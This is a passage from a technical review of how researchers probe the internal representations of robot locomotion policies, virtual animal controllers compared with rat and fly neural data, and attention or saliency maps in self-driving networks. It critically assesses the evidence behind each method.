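Both of those students had to copy a code from a teacher. In *SleepWalking*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a blind walking policy in one stage without a teacher. A 256-unit LSTM feeds a shared layer, and two further layers lead to the joint targets. During training, a side branch uses the shared layer to predict the robot's velocity, its noise-free sensor readings and the terrain heights around it, all one step ahead. Training minimises the reinforcement learning loss plus a weighted error of these predictions. The deployed robot doesn't use the branch.

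The branch makes the shared layer hold terrain information, so finding it there would be no surprise. Pan and colleagues asked whether it survives in the two later layers, which training adjusts only to produce actions. They froze the policy and fitted ridge regressions (linear probes with a penalty on large weights) to each of the three layers, with separate simulated environments for fitting and testing. The score is

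$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse guess scores below 0. They probed for the true quantity and, separately, for the side branch's own reconstruction of it. For a humanoid robot, the last layer before the action gave these scores:

| Quantity | True value | Network's reconstruction |
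|---|---|---|
| All 50 policy inputs together | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Body's linear velocity | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Joint velocities | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Body's angular velocity | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Forward slope of the terrain | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Terrain heights | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The terrain estimate reaches the last layer. The reconstructions naturally score higher than the true values, because the side branch computes them from the shared layer, while the real terrain has edges that a blind robot has not yet touched. The two scores also give a rough measure of the estimate's quality. If the reconstruction is the best possible guess from the shared layer, its errors are unrelated to anything in the later layers, and the ratio of the scores is the share of the true variation that it captures. For terrain heights that is 0.54/0.92, or about 59%. This fits the example maps, in which the reconstructed ground follows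 the outline of a staircase but smooths away its edges.

The estimate also takes time to form. When the humanoid's foot first struck a stair, the reconstructed slope was 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. The estimate rose above 0.5 within half a second, then moved towards the true value about a second after contact.

Pan and colleagues repeated the probes on a policy for the Go1, a four-legged robot. In the last layer, the direction of gravity relative to the body scored 0.85, against 0.69 on the humanoid. The reconstructed terrain heights scored lower than on the humanoid, at 0.72 against 0.92. Pan and colleagues suggest that the quadruped's policy organises terrain information more around body tilt, while the humanoid's policy contains a more explicit map of the ground.

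The gravity result may have a simpler explanation, because $R^2$ depends on how much the target varies. The probe leaves 0.31 of the variance unexplained on the humanoid and 0.15 on the quadruped. If its errors were equally large on both robots, the quadruped's tilt would need only about twice the humanoid's variance to produce that difference. A quadruped pitches with the stairs it climbs, while a humanoid has to stay nearly upright. Gravity's direction is also one of the policy's inputs, so a probe could recover it even if the policy inferred nothing about the ground.

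Another problem with the terrain scores is that the last layer determines the next joint targets, which differ between stairs and level floors, so part of the terrain signal could simply be the climbing movement. Pan and colleagues trained a version without the side branch's predictions. It did not reach terrain as difficult as the full version did, and it tracked the commanded speed less well, so the extra objective helped learning. They give only training curves for that version. Running the same probes on its layers would show how much terrain information the reward produces on its own.

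### Codes that no training target demands

The policy that OpenAI trained to manipulate a Rubik's cube with a robot hand is the best-studied case of an internal representation shaped by reward alone. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) varied the cube's size and mass, gravity and many other properties between simulations. The policy is an LSTM, and nothing in its training required it to store these values.

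The researchers collected the LSTM's state at four moments, from 0.08 to 9.6 seconds into a trial, and trained a small network to predict whether a property was above or below its average. They tested it on simulations with newly drawn values. Accuracy was close to chance at the start. It later passed 80% for the cube's size but stayed between 50% and 60% for its mass. A finer probe predicted which of eight equal bins the size fell in. Its uncertainty started at 3 bits, equivalent to guessing, and levelled off near 2 bits in about 5 seconds. Two bits corresponds to four equally likely bins, so this probe could narrow the size to about half its range, or eight or nine millimetres, though a stronger probe might do better.

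Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy stores what matters for the task, and that size affects turning a cube's face more than mass does. A related policy that tosses a plain block in the hand held more information about mass, which they attribute to mass mattering more in that task. But tossing a block also makes its mass easier to sense, since a heavy block responds differently to the same push. Size can be sensed as soon as two fingers touch opposite faces. The results therefore fit both explanations, and separating them would require testing a property that is easy to sense but irrelevant to the task.

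They also compared four block policies trained on increasingly varied simulations. Probe accuracy for size rose from 68% to 83%. Training time also rose, from 0.64 days to almost 14 across the three policies whose times they report, so variety may not be the only cause.

The experimenters also intervened on the LSTM's memory, which most probing studies don't do. In each of 10,000 simulated trials, the hand had to flip the cube 50 times. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around 4 seconds. After the tenth and thirtieth flips, the experimenters erased the memory while leaving the cube and hand as they were. The next flips were slower and then sped up again, so the memory makes the hand faster. The timing includes only trials that completed all 50 flips, to keep easier simulations from dominating the later flips.

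The hand failed more often when the experimenters changed only the physics than when they wiped only its memory. Akkaya and colleagues favour the explanation that the memory was outdated, but a cube that suddenly changes size in the fingers would be hard for any controller to handle. Changing the physics and wiping the memory at the same moment would separate the two effects.

They also tested knowledge of the body by disabling a random joint. Hands with a joint broken from the start kept improving over all 50 flips, though they never matched intact hands. When the joint broke midway, failures jumped and then declined, but performance never quite reached that of hands broken from the start.

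The evidence for walking robots is thinner. In *Learning Humanoid Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Radosavovic, Kamat and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to control the humanoid Digit, first on recorded flat-ground walking and then with reinforcement learning on rough ground. They collected the outputs of its last hidden layer on six types of terrain and plotted them with t-SNE, a method that maps vectors to two dimensions while keeping close neighbours close. The points formed six clear groups, one for each terrain, although the training used no terrain labels.

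The last hidden layer feeds directly into the joint commands, so the groups may reflect how the robot was moving. The same paper plots hip and knee angles that change between flat, uphill and downhill walking. Successive moments of one walk also resemble each other, so if each terrain contributed a single recording, the points would group by recording even on identical ground. Plotting two walks on the same terrain would show whether this happened.

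*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) reports that hidden states cluster by body type. Again, the inputs alone may explain this, because two-legged and four-legged robots have different joints and send different readings, which an untrained network would probably separate as well.

### What would show that the policy uses the estimate

A friction probe may be detecting foot sliding as well as a change in gait that the friction has already caused, such as shorter steps on ice.

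One control is to compare a probe of the hidden state with a probe of the full history of raw readings and actions. The adaptation module of Kumar and colleagues is in effect a probe of the second kind, because it learns to estimate the code from half a second of raw signals. Its success rate shows that those signals hold most of what the policy needs. None of the five studies compares the two kinds of probe.

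Another approach is to compare moments with matched gaits on different ground. Only the current stride should match, and earlier events should differ, because a network that receives identical inputs throughout its history produces identical hidden states. The 2 seconds after ANYmal leaves the whiteboard are a natural example, since the floor is normal but the decoded friction is still low. If the gait had already returned to normal, the low estimate would have to come from a memory of the slip, but Lee and colleagues do not report the gait during this interval.

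Radosavovic and colleagues recorded a nearly matched pair of walks, in which Digit's hip followed the same path on a firm trail and on sand but used more torque on sand. They did not compare the network's hidden states at matching moments in the two walks. Even if they had found a difference, it could reflect the network's own commands rather than knowledge of the ground, because the network sets the joint targets and gains that produce the torque.

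The most direct test is to overwrite the code. In the A1 controller this would mean recording the eight numbers while the robot crosses oil, then feeding them to the policy on a dry floor:

$$a_t = \pi(x_t, a_{t-1}, z^{\text{oil}})$$

If the code works as an estimate of slipperiness, the robot should walk on the dry floor as it did on oil. The experimenter would need to compare the result with that of a random code and keep the replacement in place, because the adaptation module would otherwise correct it within a tenth of a second. Replacing the code for a light payload with the code for a heavy one would test the estimate of the body in the same way.

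The test is even easier with a teacher policy, because friction is one of its explicit inputs. That input can be set to the value for ice while the simulated floor stays dry, and any change of gait must then come from the input. The five studies report neither experiment. They switch off the whole adaptation module or wipe the whole memory, which shows that the stored information matters but not which part of it concerns the ground.

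## What do simulated animals show about brains and about controllers?

Researchers can compare a simulated animal's network with a living animal's brain, whereas they can check a claim about a walking robot's network only against the robot itself. For example, they can record neurons in a real rat, train a network to move a model of the rat's body, and compare the network's activity with that of the neurons. If the two match, neuroscientists gain a model in which they can record and alter every unit. Neuroscientists can also test their methods on the network, because they already know its wiring and how it was trained.

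### One network, four tasks

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (2019), Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues built a rat's body in a physics simulator from measurements of laboratory rats. The body has 38 independent controls. Some of them pull tendons that bend several joints of the tail, spine or neck together, so the body has a few synergies before any training. The virtual rat senses its joints, its acceleration and the contact of its paws, and it sees through a 64-by-64-pixel camera on its head.

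One network learned four tasks: running along a corridor and jumping over gaps, collecting orbs in a maze, climbing out of a hilly bowl, and a timing task called two-tap. In two-tap, the rat must touch an orb with a forepaw, then touch it again 800 ± 100 milliseconds later. The network is not told which task it is in and must infer this from the camera image.

The network consists of a core and a policy. The core, an LSTM, receives the processed camera image and body signals. The policy, made of one to three further LSTM layers, receives the core's output and the body signals and produces the movements. The core learns to predict future reward and the policy learns to choose actions, but the policy's errors never adjust the core.

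Activity in the core typically rose and fell over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the policy layers changed within fractions of a second. Merel and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, to find out what each part represented.

### Comparing two populations without matching their units

Representational similarity analysis compares two populations without pairing their units, since no unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron in a rat, or even to a particular unit in another network. It measures which situations evoke similar activity in each population, then tests whether both populations group the situations in the same way.

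Merel and colleagues sorted all the moments of behaviour into 50 clusters and averaged the activity of a layer within each. This gives a matrix $X$ with one row per cluster and one column per unit. A second matrix $Y$ holds the averages of another layer or of a set of movement measurements. With the columns centred on zero, the score is the linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

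(Merel and colleagues print the numerator without the square. In that form, a layer compared with itself would not score 1.)

For example, a population's centred activity might be $(1, 1, -2)$ for walking, running and grooming, so that it is the same for walking and running but different for grooming. A measurement with values $(-1, 2, -1)$ is instead the same for walking and grooming but different for running. The products of the paired values sum to 3, and the squares of each set of values sum to 6, so the score is $3^2/(6 \times 6) = 0.25$. A measurement of $(2, 2, -4)$ would score 1, because the score does not depend on overall scale. Rotating the population's activity does not change the score either, so the information can lie in one unit or be spread over a hundred.

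The policy layers matched the fast features of movement, between 5 and 25 cycles a second, better than the core did. The core's match was moderate, and stronger for slow features. In networks with three policy layers, the layer nearest the motors matched the fast movements best. When the same behaviour occurred in two tasks, the policy layers represented it similarly, but the core's activity differed. Merel and colleagues conclude that the core holds a task-specific strategy and the policy holds movements that several tasks reuse. Networks with a single policy layer reused their representations most, which the researchers attribute to the smaller network having less capacity for separate ones.

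No layer closely matched the forces that the motors applied, not even the last one. The last layer feeds the motors, so it has to carry the commands in some form. CKA may miss them because, like PCA, it gives most weight to the directions with the most variation.

The split between core and policy follows partly from the design. The core is trained to predict reward, which favours activity that varies with the task, and the training procedure prevents the policy's objective from shaping it. The four tasks also look different through the camera, so even an untrained core might separate them. Merel and colleagues accept that the split matches the training objectives, and they count this in favour of their methods because tools developed for brains recovered a structure that the experimenters knew was there. An earlier attempt to apply neuroscience's methods to a microprocessor had raised doubts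 about them, but Merel and colleagues reply that the methods suit systems that sense and act.

They also found that units in each layer peaked one after another, filling the interval between the two taps. Plots of such sequences need care, because sorting rows of pure noise by peak time also produces a neat diagonal. For running, Merel and colleagues provided a check by sorting the units of the final policy layer by their order in one task and displaying activity in the other tasks in that same order. The sequence largely held.

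### Silencing units and overwriting them

To test the roles of the core and the policy, Merel and colleagues used two trained networks that each had a habitual way of reaching the orb in the two-tap task, such as a spinning jump. They ranked units by how strongly their activity changed during this movement, and clamped the top-ranked ones to their mean values between the two taps. The rat could no longer do the spinning jump when 64 of the 128 units in the final policy layer were clamped. Clamping core units left the jump intact, but the rat sometimes missed the orb.

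In the second experiment, a form of activation injection, Merel and colleagues averaged the activity at each moment of natural spins and wrote it into a layer's cell state while the rat was doing something else. This sometimes made the rat add a spin during the two-tap sequence, depending on its posture and what it was doing. Writing into layers closer to the motors produced spins more often. Writing into the core rarely did, but occasionally set off dashes like those the rat makes when it searches the maze.

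The dashes are the better evidence for a division of labour. Silencing half of a layer next to the motors would probably disturb any movement, whatever the layer represents, and the published comparison is between layers, not between chosen and random units. A weaker connection to the motors would make the core's effects smaller, but it would not explain why the same kind of intervention produced a different and recognisable behaviour.

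### From solving tasks to copying a rat

The first virtual rat developed its own movements. They resembled a real rat's in some ways, including a galloping rhythm of 4 to 5 strides a second, but no real rat had made them, so researchers had no neural recordings to compare with the network's activity. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2024) solved this in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* by training a network to imitate real rats that had moved freely while electrodes recorded their neurons.

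Their method, MIMIC, has an open-source successor, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *MIMIC-MJX*. It starts from the 3D positions of points on the animal's body (23 on the rat), which tracking software extracts from video. A fitting procedure finds the joint angles at which the model's body best matches those points. Reinforcement learning then trains a network to drive the body's 38 actuators so that it follows the recorded movement, with a reward for staying close to the rat's pose and a penalty for using energy. The simulator applies gravity and contact forces, so the simulated rat also has to keep its balance.

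The network consists of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z_t \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(g_t), \sigma^2(g_t)\big), \qquad a_t = D(z_t, o_t)$$

The encoder takes $g_t$, the real rat's poses over the next few moments, relative to where the simulated rat is now. It outputs the mean and spread of a probability distribution, from which the network samples $z_t$, a short list of numbers that Zhang and colleagues call the motor intention. The decoder combines $z_t$ with the current sensor readings $o_t$ and outputs the next action.

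A function like this is an inverse dynamics model. It takes the current state and a desired next state and returns the action that connects them, which inverts the physics that turns a state and an action into the next state. Because the encoder measures the target poses relative to the simulated body's current pose, this network also corrects its own errors at every step.

Forces can differ greatly between moments at which the body looks the same. Suppose a rat holds a forelimb out level. Let the limb weigh 12.5 grams, the average in the dissections by Merel and colleagues, with its centre of mass 2 centimetres from the shoulder. The muscles have to lift with a torque of

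$$0.0125 \times 9.81 \times 0.02 \approx 0.0025 \text{ newton-metres}$$

If the paw instead rests on a ledge at the same 2 centimetres and carries a quarter of the rat's 291 grams, the ledge pushes up with 0.71 newtons and the muscles have to press down with about 0.012 newton-metres. The joint's angle and speed are the same as before, but the torque is almost five times as large and acts in the opposite direction. From the joint angles alone, no one could tell which command the brain was sending. A network that controls the body has to distinguish the two situations.

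### Predicting the neurons

Aldarondo and colleagues compared the network with recordings from two parts of the rat's brain, the motor cortex and the sensorimotor striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that receives much of its output. For single neurons they used generalised linear models. In the usual form for spikes, the model predicts a neuron's firing rate $\lambda_t$ from a list of features $x_t$:

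$$\lambda_t = \exp(b + w \cdot x_t)$$

The researcher fits $b$ and $w$ on part of the recording and scores the model on the rest. If the neuron fired $n_t$ spikes in time bin $t$, the score is

$$\sum_t \big(n_t \ln \lambda_t - \lambda_t\big)$$

leaving out a term that is the same for every model. Let a neuron fire 0, 2, 0 and 2 spikes in four bins. A model that always predicts 1 scores −4. One that predicts 0.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5 scores about −2.4, and one with the same values in the opposite order about −6.8, worse than a constant guess. To compare two explanations of a neuron's activity, the researcher puts each into $x_t$ in turn. One set of features might be the rat's joint angles, and another the activity of the virtual rat's network as it imitates the same movement.

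In both brain areas, the network's activity predicted neural activity better than any feature of the real rat's movements did. Aldarondo and colleagues say this is consistent with both areas implementing inverse dynamics. Representational similarity analysis complements the single-neuron test because it compares whole populations without fitting separate weights for each neuron.

The neuron counts behind these results have since risen. Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues published an *Author Correction* in August 2025 after finding a bug in the code that extracted spikes from the recordings. The last step of the analysis dropped some cells' spikes for short, regular periods, so the filters for badly recorded cells rejected these cells even though the electrodes had tracked them well. The repaired analysis has 2,654 units from the striatum, up from 1,249, and 1,177 from the motor cortex, up from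 843. One of the prediction results now includes 1,788 striatal and 1,095 cortical neurons, up from 732 and 769.

Aldarondo and colleagues report that no finding or conclusion changed and that the effects are about as large as before. Fixing the bug was therefore close to a replication, because more than half of the striatal cells now in the analysis played no part in the original result. But these cells come from the same animals, so they don't show whether the result would hold in other rats.

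### Correcting only the errors that matter

A rat never makes a movement exactly the same way twice, and the activity of its neurons varies too. Aldarondo and colleagues report that the variability of the network's latent activity predicted the structure of the neurons' variability across behaviours. They connect this to the minimal intervention principle from optimal feedback control theory. According to this principle, a good controller corrects a deviation only if it interferes with the goal, because every correction takes effort and adds noise.

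A small case shows the arithmetic. Two joints have to produce a total displacement, and their errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$. The controller chooses corrections $u_1$ and $u_2$ that minimise the remaining error in the total plus a charge for effort:

$$(e_1 + u_1 + e_2 + u_2)^2 + r\,(u_1^2 + u_2^2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad u_1 = u_2 = -\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2 + r}$$

If both joints are off by 0.1 and $r = 0.1$, each correction is about −0.095 and removes nearly all of the error. If one joint is 0.1 too far and the other 0.1 short, the total is right and the controller does nothing. Over many repetitions, the total stays precise while variability builds up in the difference between the joints, which doesn't affect the task.

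The way MIMIC-MJX trains its networks has a similar effect. It pulls the distribution of the intention $z_t$ towards a standard bell curve. The usual penalty for each number in $z_t$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\big)$$

The penalty is zero for a number with mean 0 and spread 1, which is pure noise, and rises to about 1.8 if the spread is cut to 0.1. Precision therefore helps the network only when it adds more reward than the penalty removes. A network trained this way should obey the minimal intervention principle almost by construction, and its robustness is not surprising. The rats had no such penalty, so the informative result is that their neurons' variability followed the same pattern.

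Even that agreement could have a simpler cause. In the first virtual rat, Merel and colleagues saw activity become less variable between the two taps. The network's units had no noise of their own, so their variability came from noise in the movements, which reached the network through the senses. Neurons may likewise vary more during some behaviours because the body's movements vary more. Comparing behaviours whose movements vary equally would show how much of the agreement remains.

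### Does better prediction mean that the brain computes inverse dynamics?

The strength of the result depends on the baseline, and an untrained network that receives the same inputs is a stricter baseline than the joint angles. A network's activity is a large collection of nonlinear functions of its inputs, which a linear model can combine freely. Suppose a neuron fires whenever a joint bends away from its middle position in either direction, so that its rate follows $|\theta|$. If the joint bends both ways equally often, this rate has no correlation with the angle $\theta$, but it is exactly the sum of two hidden units, $\max(0, \theta)$ and $\max(0, -\theta)$. A network with random weights would contain many such units without having learned anything about forces. Scoring on held-out data guards against overfitting, but it doesn't remove this advantage over the joint angles.

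The network's encoder also receives the rat's upcoming poses, and neurons that prepare a movement fire before it starts. A neuron that only signals that the rat is about to rear would therefore match the network better than it matches the current pose, even if the brain computed no torques. A fair comparison would use movement features from the same future time window.

The rat's movements may not need the activity that the network predicts. In 2015 Kawai, Ölveczky and colleagues, whose experiment inspired the two-tap task, published *Motor cortex is required for learning but not for executing a motor skill*. Ölveczky is also the senior author of the virtual rodent study. If rats can carry out a practised skill without their motor cortex, an inverse dynamics signal there may be a copy of a computation done elsewhere, or may serve learning. In the terms used for friction in a walking robot,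 the signal would be readable but not used at that moment.

Comparisons of this kind also provide little evidence about how the brain is wired. Merel and colleagues found largely the same division between core and policy in every architecture they tried, with one, two or three policy layers and with or without connections that skip layers. This suggests the finding is robust, but it also means that a good match can't show which design the brain uses. The imitation network predicted the activity of neurons in both cortex and striatum, although no part of it was designed to model either.

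One argument for the result is that no neural data entered the network's training. The shape of the body, the physics and the recorded movements determined what its units respond to, and only the final weights from those units to each neuron were fitted to neural data. This makes the network closer to a prediction of neural activity than to a summary of it. Almani and colleagues also report that inverse dynamics outperformed other models of what the neurons represent. The paper describes its result only as "consistent with" its interpretation, which leaves room for other explanations.

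Changing the simulated body offers a way to separate forces from movements. An experimenter can train one network on a body of the right mass and another on a body that is too heavy, with both copying the same recordings. The movement features are then identical, but the torques differ. If the neurons follow forces, the network with the right body should predict their activity better. If both networks predict it equally well, their advantage over movement features would have to come from something else, such as their nonlinear units or their information about upcoming movements.

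In such a test, researchers have to check that the networks learned different commands. Zhang and colleagues changed the mass of the virtual rat's head, either during training or only afterwards, to see how much an inaccurate body model matters. Tracking error stayed close to normal across the range they tried. When the mass changed only after training, the network had never practised with that head, so feedback must have made up for much of the difference, as it did for the hand that barely moved under a steady push. Good imitation therefore doesn't show that the controller has the right model of the body.

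### One movement, many muscle commands

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of their method. Many different commands can produce the same movement (the degrees-of-freedom problem), so a controller that copies a movement perfectly may not send the commands that the animal's nervous system sent. They narrow the range of possible commands with a penalty on energy use, a limit on the size of the intention and the shape of the body, and call the results valid solutions that fit the recorded movement.

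Different muscle forces can produce the same movement. The biceps and triceps pull the elbow in opposite directions, so if their lever arms are equal, the joint responds only to the difference between their forces. A biceps force of 1 with the triceps relaxed moves the arm just as a biceps force of 3 against a triceps force of 2 does. A penalty on squared forces is 1 for the first pair and 13 for the second. A network trained with that penalty will therefore produce the first pair, while a mouse that stiffens its arm to steady a reach will use something like the second.

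In *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues (2025) trained a network to drive a simulated mouse arm, with four joint angles and nine muscles, to copy a mouse's reaches for a water droplet. Electrodes had recorded activity in the mouse's biceps and triceps during the same reaches. When the network was rewarded only for matching the joint angles, the simulated arm followed the movement to within a millimetre on average, but its biceps was far more active than the mouse's. Adding a penalty on the size of the commands brought the biceps closer to the recording but hardly changed the triceps. Heavier command penalties also made the arm follow the joint angles less well. A penalty on energy affected neither the match to the muscle recordings nor the movement.

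So the movement alone did not determine the muscle activity, which supports the warning about copied movements. The improvement is preliminary. Leonardis and colleagues chose the penalty weights partly by how well the simulated muscles matched the recorded ones, so some improvement was bound to appear. They present the result as a proof of concept, based on 46 reaches by one mouse. They had recorded four mice, so a natural next test would be to apply the same weights to the other three.

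Zhang and colleagues suggest rewarding the controller during training for matching recorded muscle activity or the forces under the feet. This would make the controller more like the animal, but the experimenters would need to leave some muscles or animals out of training to have data for testing it.

### A fly, and a controller that other networks reuse

*Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion* (Vaxenburg, Siwanowicz and colleagues, 2025) applies the same approach to a smaller animal. Its model of the fly, built from confocal microscope images of a dissected specimen, has 67 parts and 102 degrees of freedom. One network learned to walk from about 64 minutes of recorded walking, and another learned to fly from 216 flights totaling 43 seconds. Each network receives a desired change in the body's position and orientation, given as six numbers, and controls the legs or wings to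 produce it.

Neither network has a memory, so the walking rhythm has to come through the body, as it does in HalfCheetah. The flight rhythm comes from a separate generator, which supplies a fixed wing beat that the network only adjusts. In both real and simulated flies, small changes to the usual wing beat were enough to accelerate the body strongly.

Vaxenburg and colleagues compare the model's movement with that of real flies, including how many legs are on the ground at each walking speed and how the wings turn during a sudden change of course. They present the networks as doing a similar job to the fly's nerve cord, not as exact models of it. They also warn against giving biological meaning to the control signals, because muscles are neither pure position motors nor pure torque motors, and recommend interpreting only the resulting torques. The flight recordings come from a larger species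 of fruit fly than the one they modelled.

Reusing a trained low-level controller in another network can show what the controller has stored. Zhang and colleagues froze the rat's decoder and trained a new network that could act only by sending it motor intentions. The new network learned to escape from the hilly bowl, which a network trained from scratch to control the torques directly never did. On flat ground, the frozen decoder gave the rat a gait much like a real rat's, while the network trained from scratch produced unnatural, jittery movements.

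The network trained from scratch could run at 2 metres a second, while the one that used the decoder had a more natural gait but reached only about 0.6. That is roughly two standard deviations above the average speed in the recordings, so the new network could hardly exceed the speeds the decoder had learned to imitate. Adding noise to the decoder's body signals during imitation made it rely more on the intention, and the rat then ran faster but less naturally.

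Zhang and colleagues also applied PCA to short windows of a walking fly's intention vectors. The second and third components traced a cycle with each stride, and the first followed walking speed. This resembles the stack of orbits that the Colorado group found in the memory of its simulated ANYmal. But the fly's intention is a compressed description of the poses it is about to copy, and those poses also repeat with every stride and change with speed.

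The number of dimensions found in these networks also varies between training runs. For the mouse arm, the first three components of the intention captured 79.9% of the variance in Zhang and colleagues' network and 98% in Leonardis and colleagues' network, which used the same muscles and joints. Both results fit a low-dimensional account of reaching, but an arm with only four joint angles could hardly produce results that fit any other. Almani and colleagues describe a more specific mouse study, in which researchers used a simulated body to investigate which coordinates the motor and touch areas of the cortex use to encode prediction errors while the animal adapts its movements.

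## Do saliency and attention maps show what a driving network relies on?

A researcher can alter a walking controller's named sensor readings one at a time, but a camera-based driving network receives tens of thousands of pixel values that mean little individually. Researchers therefore usually explain such a network with a heat map over the camera frame. How much they can learn from the map depends on how they computed it and whether they changed the highlighted regions to see if the steering changed.

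### How PilotNet's map is made

PilotNet is an NVIDIA research network that steers a car from a single front-camera image. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a version with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It outputs the inverse turning radius, $1/r$, which is zero on a straight road. It learned from images paired with a human driver's steering, plus altered images in which the car seems to be off-centre or at an angle.

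A convolutional layer slides small filters over the image and produces one feature map per filter, which records where that filter responded. To make the heat map, Bojarski and colleagues average the feature maps in each layer $\ell$ into a single map $M_\ell$. They enlarge the top one to the size of the layer below, multiply the two, and repeat down to the input:

$$R_5 = M_5, \qquad R_\ell = M_\ell \odot \mathrm{enlarge}(R_{\ell+1})$$

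If the upper map is $(3, 1)$, enlarging it gives $(3, 3, 1, 1)$. Multiplying by a lower map of $(0, 2, 2, 0)$ gives $(0, 6, 2, 0)$, so the upper layer puts more weight on the left half and the lower layer locates the detail within it.

This calculation uses no gradient and ignores the three fully connected layers, so two networks with the same convolutional layers would get identical maps even if one steered left wherever the other steered right. The map shows where the convolutional layers respond strongly, but we need separate evidence to tell whether the steering depends on those places.

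The maps looked sensible. They highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars and, on roads without lane lines, parked cars or the grass at the road's edge. One map also highlighted a partly hidden construction vehicle of a kind that Bojarski and colleagues believe was not in the training data.

### Shifting the salient pixels

To test the maps, Bojarski and colleagues split each of 200 images into a salient part, where the map exceeded a threshold, and the rest. They widened the salient part by 30 pixels, then shifted the salient part, the rest or the whole image sideways and recorded the median change in the steering output, $1/r$. Shifting the salient part changed the steering in proportion to the shift, by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the rest had a much smaller effect.

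They chose the 30 pixels by trial, but the figure matches the architecture. The first three layers have filters 5 pixels wide and halve the resolution each time, and the last two have filters 3 pixels wide. A unit in the top layer therefore responds to a patch of the image whose width is

$$1 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 61 \text{ pixels}$$

or 30 on either side of its centre. The widening is reasonable, but it turns a thin lane marking into a band more than 60 pixels wide. Bojarski and colleagues don't report how much of the image the widened regions covered. If they covered most of the road, shifting them would have moved most of the steering cues whatever the map had highlighted. Shifting regions of the same area chosen at random, or by a simple edge detector, would show how much the map adds.

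The test also treats all the salient pixels as one group, so it would give the same result if the lane lines produced the whole effect and the construction vehicle did not influence the steering.

### Attention trained into the network

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, made the heat map part of the network's calculation. Their network uses convolutional layers to turn an 80 by 160 pixel image into a 10 by 20 grid with 64 numbers at each position. An LSTM scores every position from these numbers and its own previous state, and the network turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It multiplies each position's numbers by that position's weight and uses the result to compute $1/r$, where $r$ is the car's turning radius. Kim and Canny trained and tested the network on about 16 hours of video from California,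 more than 1.2 million frames, mostly from highways in clear daylight.

Researchers tested a driving network's attention map by sampling 500 points from it, grouping them into blobs across space and time, blacking out the pixels of one blob at a time and measuring how much worse the steering prediction became. On the two datasets for which they reported the result, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious, meaning that removing them did not significantly affect the output.

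The filter can discard a blob that affects steering, because it measures error rather than change in output. Suppose the human steered at 2 degrees and the network at 3. If blacking out a blob moves the network to 1 degree, its output has changed by 2 degrees but its error is still 1 degree, so the filter discards the blob. The filter may also discard both lane lines if the network can steer by either one, because blacking out one will barely change the output. It may keep other blobs only because a black patch is unlike anything in training and disturbed the network.

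A bright spot is also smaller than the area of the image that influences it. With PilotNet's filter sizes, each grid position depends on up to 61 by 61 pixels, or 29% of the image.

### Does attention explain anything?

Language model researchers argued about this question at length. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention explains an output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different outputs. Neither condition held reliably in their recurrent text classifiers. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. In one negative review, moving the attention from "waste" to "was" left the predicted score at 0.01.

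Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment changes the attention weights for each text individually, and independently of the layers that compute them. They trained complete models to give the same predictions with different attention, then tested whether those weights helped a simpler model that sees each word alone. On film reviews, the simpler model scored 0.905 (F1, a measure of accuracy) with the original weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. On medical records about anaemia, both sets of weights worked equally well. In a later study, *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the method failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks. Whether one attention pattern can be swapped for another therefore depends on the task, and swapping is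 easiest in simple classification.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's simplest test carries over directly to driving. They fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained. On a news dataset the score barely moved, from 0.964 to 0.960, and they concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Kim and Canny's comparison includes a network with an LSTM and no attention. Because their design keeps the grid positions separate, equal weights would only divide every number by 200, which later layers can undo, so this network is in effect the equal-weights baseline. These are the average steering errors in degrees on test video:

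| Dataset | LSTM without attention | With attention (three settings) |
|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.58 | 2.44 to 2.56 |
| Hyundai research centre | 1.57 | 1.18 to 1.25 |
| Udacity | 4.15 | 4.15 to 4.19 |

Kim and Canny view these figures favorably because attention does not reduce accuracy. By Wiegreffe and Pinter's standard, the attention maps deserve some trust on the Hyundai data but little on the Udacity data, where the network performs as well without attention.

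Because the positions are kept separate, later layers can give each one its own multiplier, so the brightest spot on the map need not have the most influence. For example, a position with weight 0.01 and a multiplier of 50 contributes more than one with weight 0.2 and a multiplier of 1.

### Would an untrained network give the same map?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for any saliency method. One replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. The other trains a network on shuffled labels, so it can only memorise them. A map that stays the same in either case cannot depend on what the network learned.

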